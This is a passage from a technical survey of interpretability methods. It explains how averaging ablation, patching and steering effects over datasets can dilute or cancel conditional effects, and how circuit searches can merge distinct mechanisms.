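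In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. This figure covers French text alone, so dilution by other languages can't explain why it is small. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and may spread the processing of French over more of them. So when a component's average effect is small, its conditional effect may be small too.

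Rare inputs can also mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a classification score (F1) above 0.95 out of 1. But less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The score was high anyway because the non-title examples in the test set were random tokens, very few of which come from section titles. The researchers warn that random samples and summary statistics will probably miss sufficiently rare features.

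A neuron can also be active mainly on one language without mattering to how the model processes that language. A common way to find language neurons is to count how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language, then keep those whose activity is concentrated in a few languages. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that this confuses preference with importance. They instead select neurons by intervening on them, and report that masking the neurons relevant to one language mainly harms performance in that language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites Le and Li's finding that neurons chosen by activity alone score near zero on language specificity when a researcher intervenes on them.

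Better use of the activations can narrow the gap. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of each neuron's activations across languages, including negative values. Disabling the neurons it selects does up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language, while preserving performance on other languages. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of test to culture. Zeroing a culture's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) most on text about that culture, and neurons specific to culture but not to language accounted for about 76% of the effect.

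### Heads that are dormant on some kinds of text

A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so it must attend to something. Many heads still add almost nothing to the residual stream, because they place nearly all their weight on the first token and read a vector close to zero from it. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head dormant on a token when this happens and active when it contributes substantially.

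Researchers first studied a one-layer transformer trained on artificial strings of characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. When the researchers zeroed the attention layer, the loss after ordinary characters did not change, but predictions after a trigger became worse than random guesses. Zeroing the MLP brought predictions after ordinary characters close to random, while copying remained much better than chance. The attention layer is therefore needed only after triggers. An average over all characters would still reveal its importance, because the triggers were the three most frequent characters in the data.

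Guo and colleagues found an attention head in Llama 2-7B (layer 16, head 25) that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing it greatly raised the loss on code but barely changed the loss on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested the head only on encyclopedia text would conclude that removing it has little effect. In a corpus with 5% code, its average effect would be about a twentieth of its effect on code.

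Guo and colleagues chose this head because its condition is easy to state. They report that many other heads also switch between the two states, some under subtler conditions. A researcher who can't name the condition can still measure how much a head writes on each input. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. For most models, the best way was to measure the average size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. Measuring only attention to the first token missed heads that attend elsewhere but still write very little.

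In one study, researchers could zero an average of more than 12% of a model's heads per input while keeping its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so a head removed for one question might have stayed in for the next. The result measures how many heads are idle on a typical input and doesn't justify deleting any fixed 12% of them.

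### Retrieval heads

A component can also matter only on one kind of task. When a model answers a question from a long document, some heads find the relevant passage and bring its information to the point where the model writes the answer. Researchers had usually identified these retrieval heads by checking whether a head attends to the same word that the model then produces. That check works when the model copies the answer word for word, but it misses heads that attend to one word and contribute another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is the name "Yuki", and a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the passage raises the logit of "Yuki".

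Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by how much its output directly raises the logit of the right answer. They calculate this contribution for each position in the document, add up the contributions from the relevant passage, and subtract those from the rest of the document, adjusted for length. A head that favours the answer equally from every position scores zero.

To test the selected heads, the researchers replaced each head's query vector, which determines where it attends, with its mean over 50 trials. They then gave the model 800 questions whose answers it had to infer from a passage, and scored its responses with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads this way lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best of the earlier attention-based methods lowered it to 0.292, and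 ablating random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402.

The same ablation barely changed performance on naming a city's country, answering questions about well-known facts, and simple addition and subtraction. If a test set contained 2% of these retrieval questions and 98% recall and arithmetic questions, the ablation would lower the overall score by only about 0.008. The 50 heads would look almost irrelevant on average, even though the model can't answer the retrieval questions without them.

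The score of zero therefore doesn't come from a general breakdown of the model. But the control questions are short, so they don't rule out damage to the model's use of long documents for purposes other than retrieval. Gema and colleagues found large drops on two other tests that involve searching through long text. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it must track an object through a story.

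The result applies to the 50 heads as a group, and the researchers caution against treating each one as essential. When they ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten by LOCOS. Ablating the 50 heads also reduced word-for-word retrieval in five of the six models tested, so the heads are not exclusive to inferred answers.

### When frequency is the right weight

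For some purposes, the diluted average is the right number. Someone who wants to shrink a model while increasing total loss as little as possible should remove component A before component B, because adding 2 nats of loss on one token in a thousand adds less to the total than adding 0.01 nats on every token. Weighting by frequency is correct here as long as the dataset resembles the text the model will process and an error does about the same harm wherever it occurs.

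A pruning experiment illustrates both the benefit and the risk. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) fitted an on–off switch to each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, penalizing both heads left on and any rise in loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then zeroed the 729 heads that were switched off. Perplexity on a separate part of WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16, so the model performed better on average on that text without those heads.

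They also counted passages that the model had memorised from its training data. A passage counts if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The number fell from 5,540 to 473. A single wrong token fails this test, so the count could exaggerate a small change in the model's predictions. But the gap between the top two logits also fell by about half on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, while on other text it fell from 2.02 to 1.76.

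The experiment shows that removing most of a model's heads can improve its average perplexity and still eliminate over 90% of a rare behaviour, so the improvement isn't evidence that the heads did nothing. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro wanted the model to reproduce less memorised text, because such text can expose private or copyrighted material. The experiment doesn't show that the 729 heads specialise in memorised text. Removing the same number of random heads left even fewer memorised passages, 330, though it also raised perplexity to 146.82 and so ruined the model for ordinary text.

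The relevant average for explaining a behaviour is a component's average effect on the inputs that call for that behaviour. For example, how often French occurs in a web corpus has no bearing on how the model processes French.

An overall average can still rule out some conditional effects. Suppose that ablating a component raises the loss by 0.002 nats on average and never lowers it on any token, so no gains offset the losses. By the dilution formula, the mean rise on a group that makes up a fraction p of the tokens can't exceed 0.002/p. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the limit is 0.02 nats, which is good evidence that the component matters little there. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the limit is 2 nats, as with component A. For a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million, the limit is 2,000 nats, far more than any plausible effect, so the average rules out nothing. To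 rule out a role in such a behaviour, a researcher has to collect inputs that produce it and measure the effect on those.

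## Effects of opposite sign that cancel in the average

Suppose that a component raises the logit difference by 2 on half of a dataset's prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, the same as for a component that does nothing. If the researcher drops the signs before averaging, the result is 2:

absolute mean = [|Δ(x₁)| + |Δ(x₂)| + … + |Δ(xₙ)|] / n

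The ordinary average effect is a signed mean, so it limits how large the effect in a rare group can be only if no gains offset the losses. Absolute effects can't offset each other, so the mean absolute effect in a group is always at most the overall mean absolute effect divided by the group's share of the data. Averaging absolute effects therefore makes the average more useful for ruling out conditional effects, although it doesn't cure dilution.

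### Flat averages over steep curves

Effects can also cancel when statisticians plot how a fitted model uses one of its predictors. To make a partial dependence plot, they set the predictor to the same value in every row of the data, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each row, in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

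They illustrate the difference with simulated data from the equation

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where each X is uniform between −1 and 1, and the bracket equals 1 when X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope of Y in X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and −5 + 10 = 5 when it isn't. Each case occurs half the time, so the average slope is zero. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees to 1,000 observations and found that the partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship between X₂ and the predictions. In the ICE plot, the individual curves either rose or fell in nearly straight lines.

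A model of house prices in Boston showed a milder version of this in real data. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the individual curves rose for some census tracts and fell for others, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the range of prices. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and fall in tracts with smaller ones.

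If a predictor's contribution simply adds to those of the others, all the individual curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves with different slopes show that the fitted model contains an interaction. For an ablated component, each curve has only two points, the metric with the component intact and the metric with it replaced. The difference between them is Δ(x), so a histogram of Δ(x) can serve the same purpose as an ICE plot.

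### Where the absolute value goes

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the heads of an English–French translation model one at a time. In the encoder's self-attention layers, only 8 of the 96 removals significantly changed the translation score (BLEU), and four of those improved it. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. But BLEU is a single score for a whole test set, so removing a head could improve some translations and worsen others without changing the score.

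When they turned to removing many heads at once, they ranked the heads with a formula that prevents this cancellation:

I_h = mean over x of | ∂L(x) / ∂ξ_h |

Here L(x) is the loss on input x, and ξ_h is a switch that multiplies head h's output, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal. The derivative is a linear estimate of how much removing the head would change the loss. Michel and colleagues report that taking the absolute value on each input was crucial, because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Using this ranking, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of the heads in the language model BERT, without a noticeable drop in performance.

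Ranking heads by how much the score changed when each was removed alone gave worse results. This is consistent with cancellation having distorted that ranking, but the two rankings also differ in other ways. The other ranking uses gradients instead of ablations and, unlike this one, rescales its scores within each layer.

Researchers now use similar gradient estimates to search much larger models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the change in its output between the clean and counterfactual prompts by the gradient of the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every component on a pair of prompts, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied where these estimates fail in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

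They define a component's true contribution as |E[I]|, where I is its effect on one pair of prompts and E is the mean over pairs. Their estimate is E[|Î|], where Î is the gradient estimate of I, so the absolute value comes before the averaging. They made this choice because effects of opposite sign, combined with imprecise estimates, could make an important component's score much too small. To check how much true effects cancel, they calculated a cancellation ratio for each component:

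cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of I| / (sum of |I|)

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. A component with an effect of +2 on three prompts and −2 on a fourth has a ratio of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, because its effects sum to 4 and their absolute values sum to 8. Using IOI prompts built from six names, which give 120 pairs, Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation is frequent. They did not measure how much it changes the ranking of components.

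The two definitions can disagree about a component whose true effects cancel. If the effect is +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the rest, accurate gradients would give an estimate E[|Î|] of about 2, so the component would rank high in the first search. Activation patching would then give |E[I]| = 0, and a researcher who used that formula to confirm the result would discard the component as a false positive. To keep it, the researcher has to average absolute effects in both steps.

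### A head that hurts on IOI and helps on ordinary text

An effect can also change sign between datasets. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7) is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right name on IOI prompts. On IOI alone, training seems to have produced a head that makes the model worse.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that the same head lowers the model's loss on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They explain both results by the same mechanism. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more probable. In an IOI prompt, earlier heads likewise predict a copy of "Mary", and L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary". But "Mary" is the right answer there, so the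 head makes the prediction worse.

The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether the word the model is about to copy is correct. Suppose this kind of head lowers the loss by 0.1 nats when the copy would be wrong and raises it by 0.3 nats when the copy would be right. If a quarter of the copies would be right, the average reduction in loss is 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. If fewer would be right, the head lowers the loss on average. On a dataset like IOI, where copying the name is always right, the head always raises the loss.

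McDougall and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for the mechanism. They sampled from the 5% of OpenWebText completions on which the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit, and found that 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They also found from the head's weights that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

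They measured the damage in that last experiment with KL divergence, which compares the model's full output distribution before and after an ablation. KL divergence is never negative, so inputs on which the head helps can't cancel inputs on which it hurts. The 76.9% is therefore the share of the head's influence on predictions, good or bad, that they can account for.

A circuit search that keeps only components with positive effects on IOI would leave out L10H7. McDougall and colleagues warn that such methods will not give faithful explanations, because negative heads lower the intact model's logit difference. L10H7's effect on IOI also changes when other heads are missing, since it has less to suppress if no other component predicts a copied token.

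### Steering that pushes some examples the wrong way

Cancellation can also affect experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's residual stream to make a behaviour more likely. To construct one, they usually subtract the model's activations on answers that don't show the behaviour from its activations on answers that do, and average the differences.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this method in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They multiplied each vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 before adding it, and each time recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of a line fitted to these seven results measures how well the steering works. A negative slope means the vector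 pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

On every dataset, the slope varied widely between examples and was negative for some. On several datasets, almost half of the examples had negative slopes. The average can still rise smoothly because its slope is the average of the individual slopes. If 55% of examples have a slope of 2 and 45% have a slope of −1, the average slope is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports that on a dataset about gun rights, the average rose smoothly while a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction.

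Tan and colleagues found that the format of the questions was part of the reason. On some datasets the vector worked better when the intended answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. For yes-or-no questions, it also mattered whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had randomised the labels when they constructed the vectors, so each label appeared equally often with the intended answer, but the vectors still did not work equally well for both labels. The labels explained much of the variation between examples on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

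Adding more examples probably won't solve the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from small samples with one built from 500 examples. On most of 36 datasets, about 150 examples were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 would mean the same direction. A researcher can therefore estimate the average direction quite precisely and still find that adding it pushes many individual examples the wrong way.

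### Cancellation across token positions

A circuit search may also add up a component's effects over the positions in a prompt before averaging over prompts. If a connection between two components has a score of 100 at one position and scores that add up to −100 at the others, its total on that prompt is zero, and taking the absolute value of the total still gives zero.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much this cancellation matters for IOI in GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They scored every connection with edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate to connections instead of whole components, and ranked the connections in two ways. For the first ranking, they summed the absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For the second, they summed the signed scores over the positions in each prompt, took the absolute value, and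 then summed over prompts. The two rankings can differ only if a connection has scores of opposite sign within a prompt.

| Connections compared | Share that differs between the two rankings | Share that differs in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data to measure how much the top connections change from sampling alone. Cancellation changed about four times as many of the top 1% of connections as sampling did. The effects are estimated from gradients, so some of the opposite signs could be estimation errors. The comparison also doesn't show which of the two rankings is better.

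Adding absolute scores over positions creates another problem, because many small scores can outweigh one large one. A connection that scores 1 at each of 15 positions totals 15 and outranks one that scores 10 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared the absolute totals with each connection's largest absolute score at any one position, 17.5% of the top 1% changed, against 3.6% in the control.

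Their solution, position-aware edge attribution patching, avoids both problems by scoring each connection separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which only attention heads can make. A head's query and key vectors determine where it attends, and its value vectors carry the information it reads. To score a connection between positions, the method replaces a single one of these vectors, recalculates the head's output at one position, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. A circuit can then include a head at the second "John", for example, and leave it out everywhere else.

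This works directly when every prompt has the same length and structure. When prompts vary, position 5 may be a verb in one and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, and call the set of labels a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might have the label "Subject". In a prompt about the Black Plague, both words of the name would share that label. The method adds up the scores within each span and then averages over prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and its schemas improve when it also receives information about which tokens most affect the model under study.

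The researchers tested the method with GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on IOI, on a task in which the model completes a year with a later one, and on sentences that test for gender bias. They checked how often a circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers count connections, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position. Even so, the results show that most of those extra copies aren't needed to reproduce the model's predictions.

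Opposite effects can still cancel when a schema is used, because the method adds signed scores within a span and also averages them over prompts. A schema that puts all four digits of a year in one span, for example, will miss a connection that helps at the first two digits and hurts equally at the last two. Many circuit studies still ignore position altogether. For instance, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* don't cover specialisation by position.

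### Cancellation between direct and indirect paths

Opposite effects can cancel even on one prompt at one position. A component's output reaches the final logits directly through the residual stream, and it also changes what later layers compute. The total effect is the sum of this direct effect and the indirect effects through later layers.

Suppose that on one prompt a component's direct effect is 3 and its indirect effect is −2.7. Patching the component would measure the total effect, 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total becomes about 3 − 3 = 0, and a search by attribution patching misses the component. An 11% error would hardly matter without the cancellation. Taking the absolute value for each prompt does not help, because the estimate for this prompt is already about zero.

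Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which recomputes the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking the part that passes through that layer. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so that it doesn't change when the component is patched. If the indirect effect in the example passes through a single later layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 3. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any other layer leaves the estimate near zero.

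GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 24 layers, the example component would get a score of 3/23, or about 0.13. This underestimates the total effect of 0.3, but it may be large enough to put the component on the list for activation patching, which measures the effect properly.

GradDrop was tested on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a counterfactual about Beijing. It greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so large indirect effects must have opposed it. The third had no direct effect, so its low attribution patching score must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between different indirect paths.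 GradDrop can also expose that kind of cancellation if the paths pass through different layers.

GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for studying a single pair of prompts. It helps less over many pairs because this kind of cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts, so a component that attribution patching misses on one pair will often get a high score on another. Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical bound on the effects of any components that the search still misses.

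If the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, the total effect is zero, and activation patching will show no effect either. Whether such a component matters depends on the question. Removing it alone doesn't change the output, but it may still perform a computation whose effect later layers undo.

### What absolute values cost

Absolute values prevent cancellation across inputs and positions, but they discard the direction of the effect. A head that helps by 0.3 on every prompt gets the same score as one that hurts by 0.3, and a researcher explaining how the model reaches the right answer needs to distinguish them.

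They also turn noise into apparent importance. If the measured effects are pure noise, with a normal distribution around zero and standard deviation σ, the absolute mean is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

More data doesn't reduce the absolute mean. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 inputs, it will be close to 0.4, while the signed mean will typically be within about 0.016 of zero.

| Component's effect | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
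|---|---|---|
| +0.3 on every input | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 on every input | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| +2 on half the inputs, −2 on the rest | 0 | 2 |
| Noise with σ = 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.4 |

The noisy component has a higher absolute mean than the one that reliably helps. A network with fixed weights gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, so ablating with a fixed value adds no random error. Noise arises when researchers draw replacement values at random, sample the model's responses, or use gradient estimates. Removing almost any component also shifts the output slightly, in a direction that varies between inputs and has little to do with the behaviour under study. These shifts are real effects, but they increase the absolute mean just as noise does.

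One remedy is to measure a component's effect where it should have none, and subtract that baseline. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranks 1,600 attention heads by how much mean-ablating each one reduces the model's margin in favour of its decision. At points in the text where the model had no decision to make, the same procedure still gave statistically significant effects for 591 heads, 309 positive and 282 negative. The study therefore subtracts each head's effect at those points from its effect at real decisions. When one half of the no-decision points was compared with the other, the corrected procedure showed no significant effects for any head. The study uses signed effects, but a researcher could subtract a baseline from absolute effects in the same way.

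Reporting both the absolute and signed means recovers some of the information that each one loses. Averaged over all inputs, the amount by which the component helps is half the sum of the two means, and the amount by which it hurts is half their difference. If the absolute mean is 1.5 and the signed mean is 0.5, the component helps by an average of 1.0 per input and hurts by an average of 0.5. The note on population statistics recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, but warns that a high variance can have several causes. It adds that testing one explanation after another until something fits would be p-hacking, because some grouping of the data will probably seem to explain the variance by chance.

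## One dataset, several mechanisms

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a learned feature that has a sizeable average effect on IOI prompts, even though the model uses it for only one of the two name orders. Automated circuit searches also rely on averages, for thousands of connections at once, so they can produce a circuit whose parts the model never uses together on any one prompt.

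### Why the usual search returns one circuit

Most automated searches score every connection on every example, using activation patching or a gradient estimate of it. They then rank the connections by their average scores over the dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that no step checks whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and that the procedure can't return two circuits if the model processes some examples differently.

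Suppose a dataset contains two types of prompt, and the model relies on a different connection for each:

| Connection | Score on type A | Score on type B | Average, half type A | Average, 95% type A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the prompts are split evenly between types A and B and the circuit can have only two connections, the search keeps connections 1 and 2. The circuit then works on every prompt, although no prompt needs both connections. If 95% of the prompts are type A, the search keeps connections 1 and 3, and the circuit fails on type B. Its faithfulness over the whole dataset could still be about 95%, well above the target.

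Rai and colleagues produced the even-split case in real models by mixing two tasks on purpose. They measured faithfulness as

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where m is the logit difference between right and wrong answers, and "empty" is the model running entirely on values from the counterfactual prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. One that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

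One of their mixtures, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined additions such as "10 + 50 =" with entity binding. In a typical entity-binding prompt, the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections.

| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
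|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search combined two existing sets of connections and did not find a new mechanism common to both tasks.

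The 5% limit easily allowed this. The three circuits are about the same size, and only 43% of the mixed circuit's connections belong to the addition circuit, so the mixed circuit leaves out more than half of the addition circuit. It still scores 0.92 on addition.

### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, because nobody would study addition and boxes as a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the difficulty, sentence structure or vocabulary. For example, one IOI variant has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than resampling the test prompts would explain.

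Over three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the 136 pairs transfer both ways, but this average mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names, every pair transfers both ways.

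Some of the one-way failures are large. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts that list eight boxes and ask about one of them. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. It also overlapped less with the circuits for more distant boxes. The Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

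When transfer is one-way, the circuit that works on both variants may implement a general mechanism that includes the other circuit's mechanism, or the model may use two mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence for different mechanisms, but they come from only two of the four tasks.

### Grouping examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the examples into groups before averaging, then running the usual search on each group. They tested one way of forming the groups:

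1. Score every connection on each example separately. This produces a list of roughly 10,000 scores per example for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the example's total absolute score. Replace their scores with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the examples differ most.
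4. Group the examples with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the examples and assigns each example to the nearest one. A statistical criterion can choose k, or the researcher can set it to the number of known variants.
5. Search for a circuit in each group.

The second step discards the signs of the scores. The method therefore can't separate two examples that use the same connections with opposite effects.

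The algorithm split a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The IOI groups partly followed the prompt variants, with one group mostly three-person prompts and another mostly two-person prompts. Circuits from the sequence-completion groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. When the researchers divided the same data at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

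Variants of a single task were harder to separate. In the seven pairs without transfer, at least 87% of examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of these pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, but random groups also showed such a split in two of the seven. In the other pairs, the algorithm's groups did not consistently show more structure than random ones. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants, because the statistical criterion divided these smaller datasets too finely. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right because the method often fails to beat chance on subtler differences.

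### Circuits that depend on name order or wording

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt avoids averaging altogether. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++. The method starts from components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, looking for what causes each attention head to attend where it does. A head's attention from one token to another depends on a matrix that compares the residual stream at the two positions. ACC++ splits that matrix into directions (its singular vectors) and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. Each resulting piece is one component's output along one direction. ACC++ removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, called signals, become connections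 in the circuit.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by shared signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording. Splitting IOI prompts by name order because that works for GPT-2 could therefore miss the relevant differences in another model.

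The two GPT-2 groups share many components, including head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Mover Heads. But the signals reaching this head have negative cosine similarity between the groups. When the subject's name comes first, four earlier heads write a signal onto the indirect object that Franco and colleagues interpret as "second item in a parallel pair", and the Name Mover Head attends to that name. This can't work when the indirect object comes first, so the head relies on more general signals about repetition and parallel structure. An average over both name orders would correctly rank the head as important but hide this difference in the signals it depends on.

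The interpretations are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fit, according to a statistical test that compared contexts where a signal is strong with random ones. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so part of each circuit is missing.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a similar dependence with gradient scores. They scored connections separately on each of 1,000 prompts from several templates and compared the resulting circuits. One task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups.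 Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and for a task in which the model must give a later year, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. They warn that changing a model's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on unfamiliar templates. In one example, they patched a circuit taken from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but singular verbs became more likely. Their own agreement results, however, suggest that two circuits might cover most of the task if new templates keep falling into the same two groups. The number of groups matters more than the number of possible templates, and nobody can learn it from a fixed list of templates.

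Training sparse models, which have few nonzero weights, does not seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore mean only that each component in a sparse model has more functions.

### Different circuits for the same computation

These comparisons all assume that circuits differ because the model computes the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the task the same and changing the vocabulary. Each prompt lists five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and the model should produce the target next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, defined by how often the words occur in the training data. In a fifth, they come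 from all four bands. The researchers matched the bands for word length.

The search for circuits used ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and discards any whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. It produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models and five conditions, with three sets of prompts for each.

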